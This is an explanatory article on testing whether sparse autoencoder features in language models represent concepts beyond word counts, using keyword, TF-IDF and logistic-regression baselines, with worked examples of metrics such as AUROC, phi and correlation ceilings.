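# Keyword and TF-IDF baselines for testing what neural features represent in document classification

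## Word counts, learned features and the measures used to compare them

Interpretability researchers study how language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, work internally. These models turn text into long lists of numbers, and much of the research consists of searching those numbers for single quantities, called features, that rise when the text is about some concept. A word baseline is a much older and simpler method, a rule or classifier that uses only which words a document contains and how often. Researchers compare features with word baselines because it is easy to be wrong about what a feature represents.

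Suppose a feature is high on documents about burning buildings. A reader opens the twenty documents where it is highest, finds a fire in every one, and labels the feature "building fires". But all twenty probably also contain "fire", "smoke" or "flames". If the feature responds only to those words, it will be high on a story about a manager who wants to fire a cook, and low on a description of a blaze that uses none of them. The top twenty documents would look the same whether the feature responds to the topic or only to the words. To test whether it responds only to the words, the reader has to write that explanation as a function, run it on the same documents, and compare its output with the feature's.

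### From words to numbers

The crudest such function is a keyword rule, a fixed list of terms, each a word or a short sequence of words (an n-gram). The rule marks a document positive if it contains one of the terms, or enough of them. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) warn in the textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* that handwritten rules are fragile, because data change over time and because words interact. For example, "love" is good evidence of a happy reviewer unless "don't" comes before it. An advantage of a rule is that anyone can see exactly which hypothesis it expresses, because nothing in it depends on training.

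A bag of words represents a document by the count of every term in the vocabulary and ignores their order. The vectors are long and mostly zeros. *Feature extraction*, in the user guide for the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, estimates that 10,000 short texts such as emails will have a joint vocabulary of around 100,000 words, of which each text uses 100 to 1,000. In the guide's example, "This is the first document" and "Is this the first document?" get identical vectors because word order is ignored. Counting two-word terms as well separates them, since only the question contains "is this".

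Raw counts have the drawback that "the" and "is" swamp everything else. TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) corrects for this by giving more weight to terms that occur in few documents. In the version that scikit-learn uses by default, with n documents in the collection and df(t) of them containing term t, the second factor is

idf(t) = ln[(1 + n) / (1 + df(t))] + 1

The program multiplies each count by this factor and then divides the document's vector by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that long documents do not get large vectors merely for being long. The 1s inside the logarithm, called "smoothing", act like one extra document that contains every term once, which prevents division by zero.

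Three very short documents are enough to follow the arithmetic:

- A: "the fire burned the kitchen"
- B: "managers fire the cook"
- C: "smoke filled the kitchen"

Suppose the concept is a building on fire, so A and C are positive and B is negative. B is a hard negative, a document that lacks the concept but contains a word associated with it. The keyword rule "fire" marks A and B as positive, so it gets one of the three documents right.

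For TF-IDF, a term that appears in one document has an idf of ln(4/2) + 1 = 1.693, a term in two has ln(4/3) + 1 = 1.288, and "the", which is in all three, has ln(4/4) + 1 = 1. Document A contains "the" twice and "fire", "burned" and "kitchen" once each, so its raw weights are 2, 1.288, 1.693 and 1.288. Dividing each weight by the vector's length, √(2² + 1.288² + 1.693² + 1.288²) = 3.191, gives the column for A below.

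| Term | Documents with it | idf | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 3 | 1.000 | 0.627 | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| fire | 2 | 1.288 | 0.404 | 0.445 | 0 |
| kitchen | 2 | 1.288 | 0.404 | 0 | 0.445 |
| burned | 1 | 1.693 | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| managers | 1 | 1.693 | 0 | 0.584 | 0 |
| cook | 1 | 1.693 | 0 | 0.584 | 0 |
| smoke | 1 | 1.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.584 |
| filled | 1 | 1.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.584 |

Two weights in the table look odd. "Fire" weighs slightly more in B, where it means dismissal, than in A, where something burns. TF-IDF uses only counts, so labels and word senses have no effect on the weights. "The" is the heaviest term in A, partly because the corpus is tiny and partly because of the 1 at the end of the formula. In a collection of 10,000 documents, a word found in just one of them would have an idf of about 9.5, against 1 for "the". The added 1 keeps terms that occur everywhere from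 dropping out completely, according to scikit-learn's *TfidfTransformer* documentation.

Other versions of TF-IDF give no weight to words that appear in every document. *Common TF-IDF Variants Arise as Key Components in the Test Statistic* (Ahmed, Sheridan and colleagues, 2026) defines TF-IDF as the count times ln(n / df(t)), which is exactly zero for a word like "the" that every document contains. It also describes a binary variant that replaces the count with 1 if the term is present. The difference matters because words are bursty. An article that mentions a "candidate" once tends to mention one again, so the tenth occurrence is much weaker evidence about the topic than the first. Because "a TF-IDF baseline" can mean several slightly different functions, readers should check which one a given study ran.

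### The word classifier

None of this yields a yes or a no. For that one needs weights that connect terms to the label, and the usual way to get them is logistic regression. The classifier multiplies each entry xᵢ of the document's vector by a weight wᵢ, adds everything up together with a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

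Jurafsky and Martin classify a film review using six inputs. The review contains three words from a list of positive words (weight 2.5 each), two from a list of negative words (−5.0 each), the word "no" (−1.2), three first- or second-person pronouns (0.5 each) and no exclamation mark (2.0 if present). The log of its length is 4.19 (weight 0.7). With a bias term of 0.1, the weighted sum is 0.833, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. A word classifier does the same calculation with one input per term, so it has tens of thousands of weights instead of six.

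Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss on labelled documents small. The loss on a document is −ln of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. For the review above, the loss is −ln 0.70 = 0.36 if the correct label is positive and −ln 0.30 = 1.2 if it is negative.

An unregularised linear classifier overfits easily when there are more terms than documents. Nearly every document contains some rare word that identifies it, and large weights on those words can reproduce the training labels perfectly without helping on new text. Regularisation penalises large weights, commonly through the sum of their squares (an L2 penalty). scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* applies an L2 penalty by default, and a smaller value of its parameter C shrinks the weights more strongly towards zero. An L1 penalty uses the sum of absolute values instead and tends to set many weights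 to exactly zero, which leaves a shorter list of terms to read.

A word classifier trained on A, B and C would learn almost nothing from "fire", which occurs in one positive and one negative document. It would put much of its weight on "kitchen", which occurs in both positive documents and not in the negative one. It would then classify all three documents correctly, although a kitchen is no evidence of a fire. The same thing happens with three thousand documents if the positive ones come from a different source or period than the negative ones. A word classifier therefore tests something broader than a keyword list does, because it can use any words that go with the label in this particular collection, not only those someone guessed belong to the concept.

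### Features and pooling

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each of its layers it computes a vector for every token, the token's activations. Single entries of that vector rarely mean anything a person can name, since one entry usually takes part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that researchers train to re-express the vector in more readable units. For an activation vector x it computes

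a = φ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂a + b₂

where φ is a simple function that typically turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b so that the reconstruction x̂ comes close to x, while a penalty keeps most entries of a at or near zero. The vector a is longer than x, so the SAE has many units to choose from but may use only a few at a time. Each entry of a is a latent, and a feature in the sense that matters here is one such latent, taken as a sign of a concept.

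Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use an SAE with 65,536 latents on the 50th layer of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. In their procedure for naming a latent, another language model receives ten random phrases on which the latent is active and ten on which it is not, and describes what the active ones have in common. This takes little work and usually produces sensible descriptions, but it cannot always distinguish a latent for building fires from one for the word "fire". If all ten active phrases mention a building fire and contain that word, both descriptions fit equally well.

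A learned feature may represent more than the presence of a word. In models of this type, the activations on a token depend on that token and everything before it, so a feature can take one value on "fire" after "the" and another on "fire" after "managers". A word count can't distinguish the two. Jiang and colleagues contrast bag-of-words vectors, which people can read but which ignore context, with SAE latents, which they present as both readable and sensitive to context. Testing is needed to determine whether a particular feature uses the context.

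A feature has a value for each token, while the label belongs to the document, so some step has to turn many values into one. This is pooling, and the common choices are the maximum, the mean and the sum. Suppose that on document A a fire feature has the activations 0, 4, 3, 0 and 1 (invented numbers). The maximum is 4, the sum 8 and the mean 1.6. Now append fifteen tokens about the weather on which the feature is silent, and compare the result with a different text of twenty tokens on which it has a faint 0.5 throughout:

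| Document | Maximum | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 5 tokens | 4 | 8 | 1.6 |
| A with 15 silent tokens added | 4 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 20 tokens at 0.5 each | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 |

The padded version of A scores far higher than the faint document by the maximum, but lower by the sum or the mean. The choice between these summaries can therefore change a ranking of documents, and any correlation computed from it, even though the feature is the same. The maximum suits a concept that may appear in one sentence of a long text, while the mean suits properties of the whole text, such as its language or tone. The sum grows with length, which makes it misleading if positive documents happen to be longer, especially when the comparison is with TF-IDF vectors whose normalisation has removed length.

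Jiang and colleagues take the maximum of a feature's activations across a document. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, sum the activations instead. In many of their runs they then binarise each sum, replacing it with 1 if it exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Their formula sets the threshold at 1, but elsewhere they describe the test as whether the feature rose above zero. Like a keyword rule, a binarised feature gives one yes or no per document, so the two are easy to compare.

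### Who has seen the labels

A word classifier fits thousands of weights to labels for the exact concept being tested, using documents much like those in the test set. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), by contrast, is trained without labels to reconstruct activations, so if one of its features tracks a concept such as building fires, that is a by-product of the training.

Researchers usually do use labels at one point, to pick the feature. Choosing the latent that best matches the label from 65,536 candidates is a mild form of training. The choice can draw at most 16 bits from the labels (2¹⁶ = 65,536), plus a little for a threshold, which is far less than a vector of fitted weights can draw. On a small sample, this is still enough to inflate the chosen latent's score, because part of its lead over the other candidates is luck. The remedy for both the latent and the classifier is to choose or train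 on one set of documents and measure on another. The classifier's held-out score is the probability it gives to a document outside its training set. Like a pooled feature, this score is a single number per document.

### The measures

Suppose a keyword rule runs on 100 documents, 20 of which are positive. It marks 15 of the positives (true positives, TP) and misses 5 (false negatives, FN). It also marks 10 of the 80 negatives (false positives, FP) and leaves the other 70 unmarked (true negatives, TN).

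Accuracy is the share of documents that the rule gets right:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 85/100 = 0.85

This sounds better than it is, since marking nothing would score 0.80. Jurafsky and Martin give a more extreme example in which 100 tweets in a million are about a certain company's pies. A program that always answers "not about pie" would have an accuracy of 99.99% but find none of the 100 tweets.

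F1 combines precision, the share of marked documents that are truly positive, with recall, the share of positive documents that the rule marks. Macro F1 computes this once for each class, treating that class as the positive one, and averages, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), macro F1 = the mean of F1 over the classes

For the rule, precision is 15/25 = 0.60 and recall is 15/20 = 0.75, so F1 on the positive class is 0.67. F1 on the negative class is 0.90, so macro F1 is 0.78. The pie program's macro F1 is about 0.50.

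AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs a score and no threshold. It is the chance that a random positive document scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Tied scores matter with SAE features because many of these features are exactly zero on most documents. A yes/no rule also produces many ties, and its AUROC is the average of its recall on the two classes, here (0.75 + 0.875)/2 = 0.81.

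The Pearson correlation between a score and a 0/1 label has a name of its own, the point-biserial correlation. It asks how far apart the average scores of the two classes are, relative to the overall spread:

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

M₁ and M₀ are the mean scores of the positive and negative documents, s is the standard deviation over all documents, and p is the share of positive documents. The correlation is called univariate when it is reported for a single variable, either one feature or one word count.

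If the score is itself 0 or 1, the same quantity is called the phi coefficient, and the four counts are enough to compute it:

φ = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The rule's phi coefficient is (1,050 − 50)/√3,000,000 = 0.58. The point-biserial formula gives the same value, with M₁ = 0.75, M₀ = 0.125, s = 0.433 and p = 0.2.

The same rule on the same documents therefore has an accuracy of 0.85, a macro F1 of 0.78, an AUROC of 0.81 and a correlation of 0.58. A high score on one measure does not guarantee a high score on another. In *The Influence of Feature Representation of Text* (Martinčić-Ipšić, Miličić and Todorovski, 2018), a TF-IDF classifier tested on Reuters news had an AUROC of 0.98 but an F1 of only 0.56 on the small class of shipping stories.

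### What "more than surface text" can mean

The model's only input is the text, and a feature is a fixed calculation on what the model computes from that text. Two identical documents therefore get identical values, and any information about the label in the feature is already in the words and their order. Papers and blog posts sometimes describe a feature as capturing something beyond the surface text, but this cannot be literally true.

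A claim that a feature goes beyond word counts is definite only if it names the word baseline, meaning which terms are counted and what kind of function is applied to the counts. A feature that goes beyond the keyword "fire" may still be a weighted sum over forty words of firefighting vocabulary, which a logistic regression would match. A feature that no weighted sum matches may still follow from a more flexible function of the same counts, such as one in which "fire" counts only if "managers" is absent. No function of single-word counts can separate "the cook sued the manager" from "the manager sued the cook", because both have the same counts, so a feature that separates them must respond to word order. If the vocabulary includes two-word terms, a weighted sum can separate them, because "cook sued" appears only in the first and "manager sued" only in the second. If terms can be as long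 as the documents, every document becomes its own term, and a function of the counts can reproduce any feature on documents it has already seen.

A feature that exceeds the baseline also does not necessarily represent the concept. Word counts could not reproduce a feature that took random values, but such a feature would represent nothing. It is perhaps more tempting to make the reverse mistake and assume that a feature follows only vocabulary because word counts can reproduce it. Some concepts have such distinctive vocabulary that a word classifier finds nearly every case. On ordinary documents, a feature that followed the concept would then look almost the same as one that followed the vocabulary. Only documents such as B and C, where the word appears without the fire or the fire without the word, can separate the two.

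## Why a classifier can win on accuracy and a single feature on correlation

A trained word classifier can sort more documents correctly than a neural feature does, even when the feature correlates with the label more strongly than any single word. This is usually because the accuracy comparison sets the feature against all the words together, while the correlation comparison sets it against one word at a time. The higher correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that the feature holds information the words lack.

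### A thousand documents and twenty keywords

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 documents are about a building fire (the positives). Each of twenty keywords, such as "smoke", "flames" and "blaze", occurs in 10% of the positives and 1% of the negatives. The keywords occur independently within each class, so a positive document that contains "smoke" is no more likely than other positives to contain "flames". A single neural feature, treated as either on or off, is on for 70% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. These numbers are invented, and the counts below are expected values, so they don't reflect chance variation or overfitting.

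One keyword marks 50 positives and 5 negatives. It is nearly always right when it appears, but it misses 450 positives, so its accuracy is only (50 + 495)/1,000 = 54.5%. Its correlation with the label, the phi coefficient, is

φ = (50 × 495 − 5 × 450) / √(55 × 945 × 500 × 500) = 0.20

The feature marks 350 positives and 50 negatives. Its accuracy is 80% and its correlation is

φ = (350 × 450 − 50 × 150) / √(400 × 600 × 500 × 500) = 0.61

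The feature's correlation is three times that of any of the twenty keywords.

A classifier that uses all twenty keywords amounts here to the rule "mark the document if it contains any of them", as the log-odds below show. A positive document contains none of the keywords with probability 0.9²⁰ = 0.122, and a negative one with probability 0.99²⁰ = 0.818. The classifier therefore marks 87.8% of the positives and 18.2% of the negatives, which gives an accuracy of (0.878 + 0.818)/2 = 84.8%. This is higher than the feature's accuracy, even though the feature has a higher correlation than any single word.

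The discrepancy disappears when the classifier's output is also treated as a single variable, because its yes/no predictions correlate with the label at 0.70, compared with 0.61 for the feature.

| Variable | Accuracy | Correlation with the label | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One keyword | 54.5% | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| The feature | 80.0% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Any of the 20 keywords | 84.8% | 0.70 | 0.85 |

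The feature did better than the single words, but the classifier did better than the feature on every measure in the table. A rule that looks for any of twelve keywords has an accuracy of 80.2% and a correlation of 0.61, almost exactly the same as the feature's.

### Why weak evidence adds up

Twenty keywords together make a good classifier even though each is a poor one on its own, and Bayes' theorem shows why. The odds that a document is positive are the odds before reading it, multiplied by one factor for each keyword. The factor for a keyword that is present is 0.10/0.01 = 10, because the keyword is ten times as common in positive documents. The factor for an absent keyword is 0.90/0.99 = 0.91. Multiplying the factors assumes that the keywords are independent within each class, and statisticians call the resulting method naive Bayes.

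Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. A keyword that is present adds ln 10 = 2.303 to the log-odds, and one that is absent subtracts 0.095. Half of the documents are positive, so the log-odds start at zero, and a document with k of the twenty keywords ends up at

z = 2.303k − 0.095(20 − k) = 2.398k − 1.906

This is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, which is the form logistic regression fits. Given enough documents of this kind, logistic regression would learn roughly these weights.

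| Keywords in the document | Positive documents | Negative documents | Log-odds z | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61 | 409 | −1.91 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 135 | 83 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 143 | 8 | 2.89 | 0.95 |
| 3 or more | 162 | under 1 | 5.29 or more | over 0.99 |

The log-odds are negative with no keyword and positive with one, so the classifier reduces to "any keyword present". Most of its errors are on the 83 negative documents with exactly one keyword and the 61 positive documents with none.

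The gap between the classes, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the number of keywords. With twenty keywords, positive documents contain 2 on average and negative ones 0.2. With m keywords, the gap between the two averages is 0.09m, while the spread of the counts within a class grows only as √m. The gap is therefore 0.40 standard deviations for one keyword and 1.80 for twenty.

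This example assumes that keywords occur independently, which they don't in real documents. Reports that mention smoke tend to mention flames too, so the second word adds less than the first. If all twenty keywords always appeared together, the classifier would be no more accurate than one keyword, at 54.5%. On the other hand, a real word classifier can use thousands of terms. The example shows that the pattern can have a simple explanation, but not how large the effect is in a given collection.

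The classifier's correlation with the label depends on how its output is expressed. It is 0.70 for the yes/no decisions, 0.67 for the log-odds z and 0.74 for the probabilities. The log-odds and the probabilities put the documents in the same order, so both have an AUROC of 0.90. All three correlations happen to be above the feature's 0.61, but they differ from each other by up to 0.07, and this difference can be far larger.

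### The ceiling on a rare word's correlation

A single word would still struggle against the feature if it were a perfect sign of fire, because a rare word cannot have a high correlation with a common label. Let p be the share of documents that are positive and q the share that contain the word, with q no larger than p. The best possible case for the word is that every document containing it is positive. The share of documents that both contain the word and are positive is then q itself, and the correlation is

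φ_max = (q − pq) / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)) = √(q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)))

*A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data* (2024) credits this square-root form to Emrich and Piedmonte (1991). For a word in 5% of the documents, all of them positive, when half of all documents are positive, it gives

φ_max = √(0.05 / 0.95) = 0.23

This word appears only in documents that have the label, yet its correlation with the label is only 0.23. Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, prove that φ reaches 1 only if the two events coincide, which requires them to be equally common. A word found in 50 documents therefore cannot reach a φ of 1 with a label that applies to 500.

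The same ceiling can make strong relationships look weak in other fields. Pohle and colleagues discuss a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, in which 2 of 199 vaccinated patients died, compared with 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients. The death rate was about twelve times as high without vaccination, but φ is 0.23, which most readers would call weak. With only 21 deaths among the 357 patients, and groups of these sizes, φ could not have exceeded 0.28.

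Olivier and Bell (2013), in *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables*, found this problem in data on cars overtaking a cyclist. The cyclist wore a helmet in 48.8% of all passes, and 4.7% of all passes were unsafe. With those shares, the formula gives a maximum correlation of about 0.23 between helmets and unsafe passes. They recommend the odds ratio, which has no such ceiling. In terms of a rule's true and false positives and negatives, it is (TP × TN)/(FP × FN).

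One way to correct for the ceiling is to divide φ by it. For positive associations, this gives Cole's coefficient, one of the measures that Pohle and colleagues favour. In the running example, the ceiling is 0.24 for the keyword, which occurs in 5.5% of the documents, and 0.82 for the feature, which fires on 40%.

| Measure | One keyword | The feature |
|---|---|---|
| φ | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Ceiling on φ | 0.24 | 0.82 |
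| φ divided by its ceiling | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Odds ratio | 11 | 21 |

A single keyword comes closer to its maximum possible correlation than the feature does, but the feature is ahead again on the odds ratio. Pohle and colleagues count both measures as proper. They define "stronger dependence" only for pairs of events with the same frequencies, so there may be no right answer to whether a feature that fires on 40% of the documents is more closely tied to the label than a word that appears in 5.5%.

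φ is a good measure for judging a classifier, since a perfect classifier marks exactly the positive documents. A rare word deserves its low φ score because it can't identify most of the fires on its own. But the low score doesn't mean that the information the word carries is unreliable.

A feature can exceed the correlation ceiling for single words by responding to several synonyms. If ten words each appear in a different 50 of the 500 positive documents and in none of the negatives, each word has a φ of 0.23. A feature that responds to all ten fires on exactly the positive documents and has a φ of 1. It doesn't use context or word order, and a keyword rule with ten entries would reproduce it. A word classifier can combine the words in the same way by giving all ten positive weights, and differs only in that it learned its list from the labels. We would therefore expect a feature that only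 detects a set of words to have a higher correlation than the best single word.

Some words are also too rare for any test to detect their association with a class. *Rarity of microbial species* describes the same problem in ecology: when two species are scarce, even the largest possible number of joint sightings may fall within the range expected by chance. If half of all documents are positive, a word that occurs in just four documents cannot reach significance at the usual 5% level, because all four will be positive by chance about one time in sixteen. A list of individually significant words will therefore leave out much of the vocabulary that a classifier can use.

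### A perfect classifier with a low correlation

So far the classifier has won on correlation as soon as its output entered the comparison. It can also lose. Suppose a different classifier gives every negative document a score of 0, 90% of the positives a score of 1, and the remaining 10% a score of 20. Any cut between 0 and 1 sorts all 1,000 documents correctly. The mean score is 2.9 for positives and 0 for negatives, and the standard deviation over all documents is 4.28, so the correlation of the raw score with the label is

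r = (2.9 − 0) / 4.28 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.34

This is well below the feature's 0.61, even though the feature puts 200 documents in the wrong class and the classifier none.

The 50 documents that score 20 lower the classifier's correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so a high correlation with a 0/1 label requires nearly equal scores within each class. Those 50 documents raise the mean of the positives somewhat, but they raise the standard deviation far more. If they had scored 1 like the other positives, the correlation would be exactly 1. In this example, the correlation is lower because the classifier is more confident about documents it already gets right.

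The artefact shows up in a comparison with AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. The classifier's AUROC is 1, since every positive document scores above every negative one, and the feature's is 0.80. The artefact also shows up when the classifier's scores are transformed. If the scores of 0, 1 and 20 are log-odds, the sigmoid converts them to probabilities of 0.50, 0.73 and nearly 1, and the correlation rises from 0.34 to 0.91. Replacing the scores with yes/no answers raises the correlation to 1.

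Real scores can easily have this shape. Log-odds have no upper limit, so a long article full of firefighting vocabulary can score far above a short but clear one. Summing a feature's activations creates the same problem, so the artefact can also lower the feature's correlation. A gap in raw correlation is not worth interpreting until someone has checked whether it also appears in the AUROC.

### Thresholds

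The opposite artefact makes a good feature look inaccurate. Suppose a feature has a value of 10 on every positive document, 0 on half of the negatives and 1 on the other half. Its correlation with the label is 0.997. If the researcher treats any value above 0 as a positive prediction, the feature classifies every positive document correctly but gets 250 negatives wrong, so its accuracy is 75%. The word classifier from the running example, with an accuracy of 84.8%, would seem better. With a threshold of 5 instead of 0, the feature makes no errors.

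A threshold of zero is a natural way to turn an SAE latent into a yes-or-no prediction, but it works less well as documents get longer, because some token is more likely to produce a faint activation. Logistic regression learns its constant b from the labels, and b sets the classifier's threshold. A fair comparison requires choosing the feature's threshold on the training documents too.

### When positive documents are rare

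The share of positive documents affects accuracy and correlation even if the feature and the keywords remain equally common within each class. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 documents are about fires. The feature is still active on 70% of positives and 10% of negatives, and each keyword is as frequent in each class as before.

| Rule | Accuracy, half positive | φ, half positive | Accuracy, 5% positive | φ, 5% positive |
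|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature | 80.0% | 0.61 | 89.0% | 0.39 |
| Any keyword | 84.8% | 0.70 | 82.1% | 0.37 |
| Three or more keywords | 66.1% | 0.44 | 96.5% | 0.54 |
| Mark nothing | 50.0% | undefined | 95.0% | undefined |

The feature's accuracy goes up and its correlation goes down, even though its behaviour is the same. Because positives are so rare here, errors on negative documents largely determine both measures, and the feature makes fewer of them than the "any keyword" rule (10% against 18%). It therefore overtakes that rule on both, but it is less accurate than marking no documents as positive.

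A word classifier trained on the rarer mix would require three keywords, because its constant would shift by ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94, leaving a document with two keywords just below zero. It would then beat the feature on both measures again, though it would find only a third of the fires. The AUROC stays at 0.90 for the keyword count and 0.80 for the feature whatever the mix, because AUROC compares one positive document with one negative document at a time, regardless of how many there are of each. So a study that trains its classifier on balanced data, tests on a stream where positives are rare, and reports only accuracy could get almost any ranking.

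Rankings also depend on the metric in real data. *A Bulletproof Business?* (2026), a study of Telegram messages that advertise internet infrastructure services, compares a keyword dictionary with logistic regression on TF-IDF features. It uses 261 messages, each of which can have several labels. The TF-IDF classifier had higher precision, got every label right on a larger share of messages, and had a higher micro-F1, which pools the decisions for all labels and so depends mostly on the common ones. The dictionary had higher recall and macro-F1. The test set was a quarter of the messages, about 65, so some of these differences may be noise.

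### The best of 24,576 features

The examples so far assume the feature was chosen in advance. If a researcher instead picked it from thousands of latents for how well it matched the label, part of its correlation is due to chance, and the researcher can estimate how large that part could be.

For normally distributed variables, the chance correlation of one useless variable follows a known distribution, which *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) uses as its starting point. The squared correlation averages 1/(n − 1) on n documents, so with 1,000 documents a typical size is about 0.03. The largest among many useless variables is another matter. Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, shows that the best of m such variables has a correlation, ignoring its sign, close to

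r_max ≈ √(1 − m^(−2/(n − 2))) ≈ √(2 ln m / n)

where the simpler form on the right holds if n is much larger than ln m. For an SAE with 24,576 latents and 1,000 documents, this gives √(2 × 10.11 / 1,000) = 0.14. With 100 documents the fuller formula gives 0.43, which could easily pass for a discovery.

| Documents | One useless feature, typical size | Best of 24,576 useless features |
|---|---|---|
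| 100 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Zhang proves the result for independent, normally distributed variables and a label with any distribution. SAE latents are neither independent nor normal, since most of them are zero on most documents, so the figures are only a rough guide. The ceiling on φ also limits rare latents. When half the documents are positive, a yes/no latent that fires on fewer than about 20 of 1,000 documents cannot reach 0.14, even if every document it fires on happens to be positive. Luck in the selection does not come close to explaining the 0.61 in the running example, but it is a more serious concern for a correlation of 0.2 or a study with a hundred documents.

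Some selection methods search for the highest correlation without being described that way. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) standardises each SAE latent to have a standard deviation of 1, then computes the absolute difference between its means in the two classes. By the point-biserial formula, that difference is |r| / √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of documents in one class. The square root is the same for every latent, so ranking latents by the difference is the same as ranking them by the size of their correlation with the label. A latent at the top of the list therefore has a high correlation on those documents by construction. Logistic regression minimises its loss on the labels rather than the distance from a perfect correlation, so the selected feature has a small advantage when the two are compared on correlation.

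Picking the best single term from a vocabulary of 100,000 inflates its correlation by chance about as much as picking the best latent does. Chance can inflate the fit of a classifier that combines terms even more. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) illustrates this with simulated independent variables, where the best combination of four irrelevant variables fits the target more closely than the best single one. Testing on new documents removes the inflation for both terms and latents, as long as nobody used those documents to set either threshold.

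### Comparing like with like

No published study appears to report both a word classifier with higher accuracy than a single feature and a higher correlation for that feature than for any word, on the same documents. The explanation here therefore rests on constructed examples. The arithmetic is certain, but how often it accounts for a real discrepancy is unknown.

The closest case is *Initial Experiments Using SAEs to Help Detect AI Generated Text*, an informal online write-up about distinguishing human-written paper abstracts from ones generated by GPT-3.5-Turbo. It averages the activations of 24,576 SAE latents from GPT-2 Small over the first 49 tokens of each text. On 2,000 held-out texts, a simple n-gram classifier was 90.4% accurate with 5,570 terms and 90.9% accurate with 104,830. With only a handful of inputs for each method, SAE latents did better than n-grams.

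We would expect this if the pooling explanation were right, since each latent can gather many expressions and each n-gram is only one, but we would also expect it if the latents used context. The write-up gives no correlations between single latents and the label, so we can't tell whether the rankings would have differed by metric. A classifier over all the latents beat the word classifiers, reaching 94.4%.

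A comparison between a single feature and a word classifier should score both on the same held-out documents with the same metric. If the feature's result is a correlation, it should be compared with the correlation of the classifier's score, not that of the best single word. If the classifier's result is an accuracy, the feature needs a threshold chosen on the training documents. Yes/no predictions should not be compared with graded scores. For comparisons between graded scores, AUROC is safer than correlation, which depends on the scale of the scores. The table can still include the best single word's correlation to address the narrower question of whether the feature merely detects that word.

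*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) makes a similar comparison, but with a neural score instead of a single SAE latent. It trains TF-IDF logistic regression on each dataset's text and compares its AUROC with the neural score's on the same test set. For toxic language, TF-IDF reaches 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled documents, and the neural score reaches 0.952 without any labels from that dataset. With 500 labels, TF-IDF drops to 0.836. This widens the neural score's lead from 0.05 to 0.12 even though the neural score is unchanged, so the word classifier's result has to be reported with the number of labels used to train it.

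## Building a word baseline and checking the dataset with it

A neural feature can look impressive merely because the word baseline is weak, for instance a list of five hastily chosen keywords or a classifier trained on too few documents. The opposite mistake is to expect a single feature, which nobody trained on the label, to match a classifier with 50,000 fitted weights. A fair comparison gives both sides roughly the same freedom to fit the label. The simplest way to do this is to build several word baselines of increasing strength and match each with a neural counterpart.

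### Four baselines and their counterparts

| Word baseline | Neural counterpart | What the labels decide |
|---|---|---|
| The best single term | The best single feature | Which term or feature, and its threshold |
| A keyword list written in advance | One feature picked by its description | At most a threshold |
| k terms chosen by a sparse classifier | k features chosen the same way | Which k, and a weight for each |
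| TF-IDF logistic regression on all terms | Logistic regression on all features | A weight for every term or feature |

A feature that responds to many synonyms can easily beat the best single term. The single-term baseline is still worth running because some features follow one word, and this is the easiest way to find them. A keyword list is a fairer comparison for one feature. If the researcher used labels to pick the feature, the list's author may use the same training labels to revise the list.

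For the third pairing, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers a usable recipe. It fits the same logistic regression with an L1 penalty to SAE features and to a baseline of linguistic measurements. After each training step, the program changes every weight w to

w ← sign(w) × max(|w| − ηλ, 0)

where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty. If ηλ is 0.01, a weight of 0.30 shrinks to 0.29 and a weight of −0.004 becomes exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer inputs, so a researcher can raise it on each side until k terms and k features remain. The survivors' weights are too small by then, and refitting them without the L1 penalty corrects this. The surviving terms are not a full inventory of the useful ones. If "smoke" and "flames" usually occur together, the classifier may keep one and drop the other.

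The penalty on a feature's weight depends on the feature's scale. To add 1 to the log-odds, a feature with a typical activation of 100 needs a weight of 0.01, while a feature with a typical activation of 0.1 needs a weight of 10. The penalty on the second is a thousand times larger, although both may be equally informative. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* therefore divides each SAE feature by its root mean square over the training texts, which leaves zeros at zero. It also standardises the linguistic measurements.

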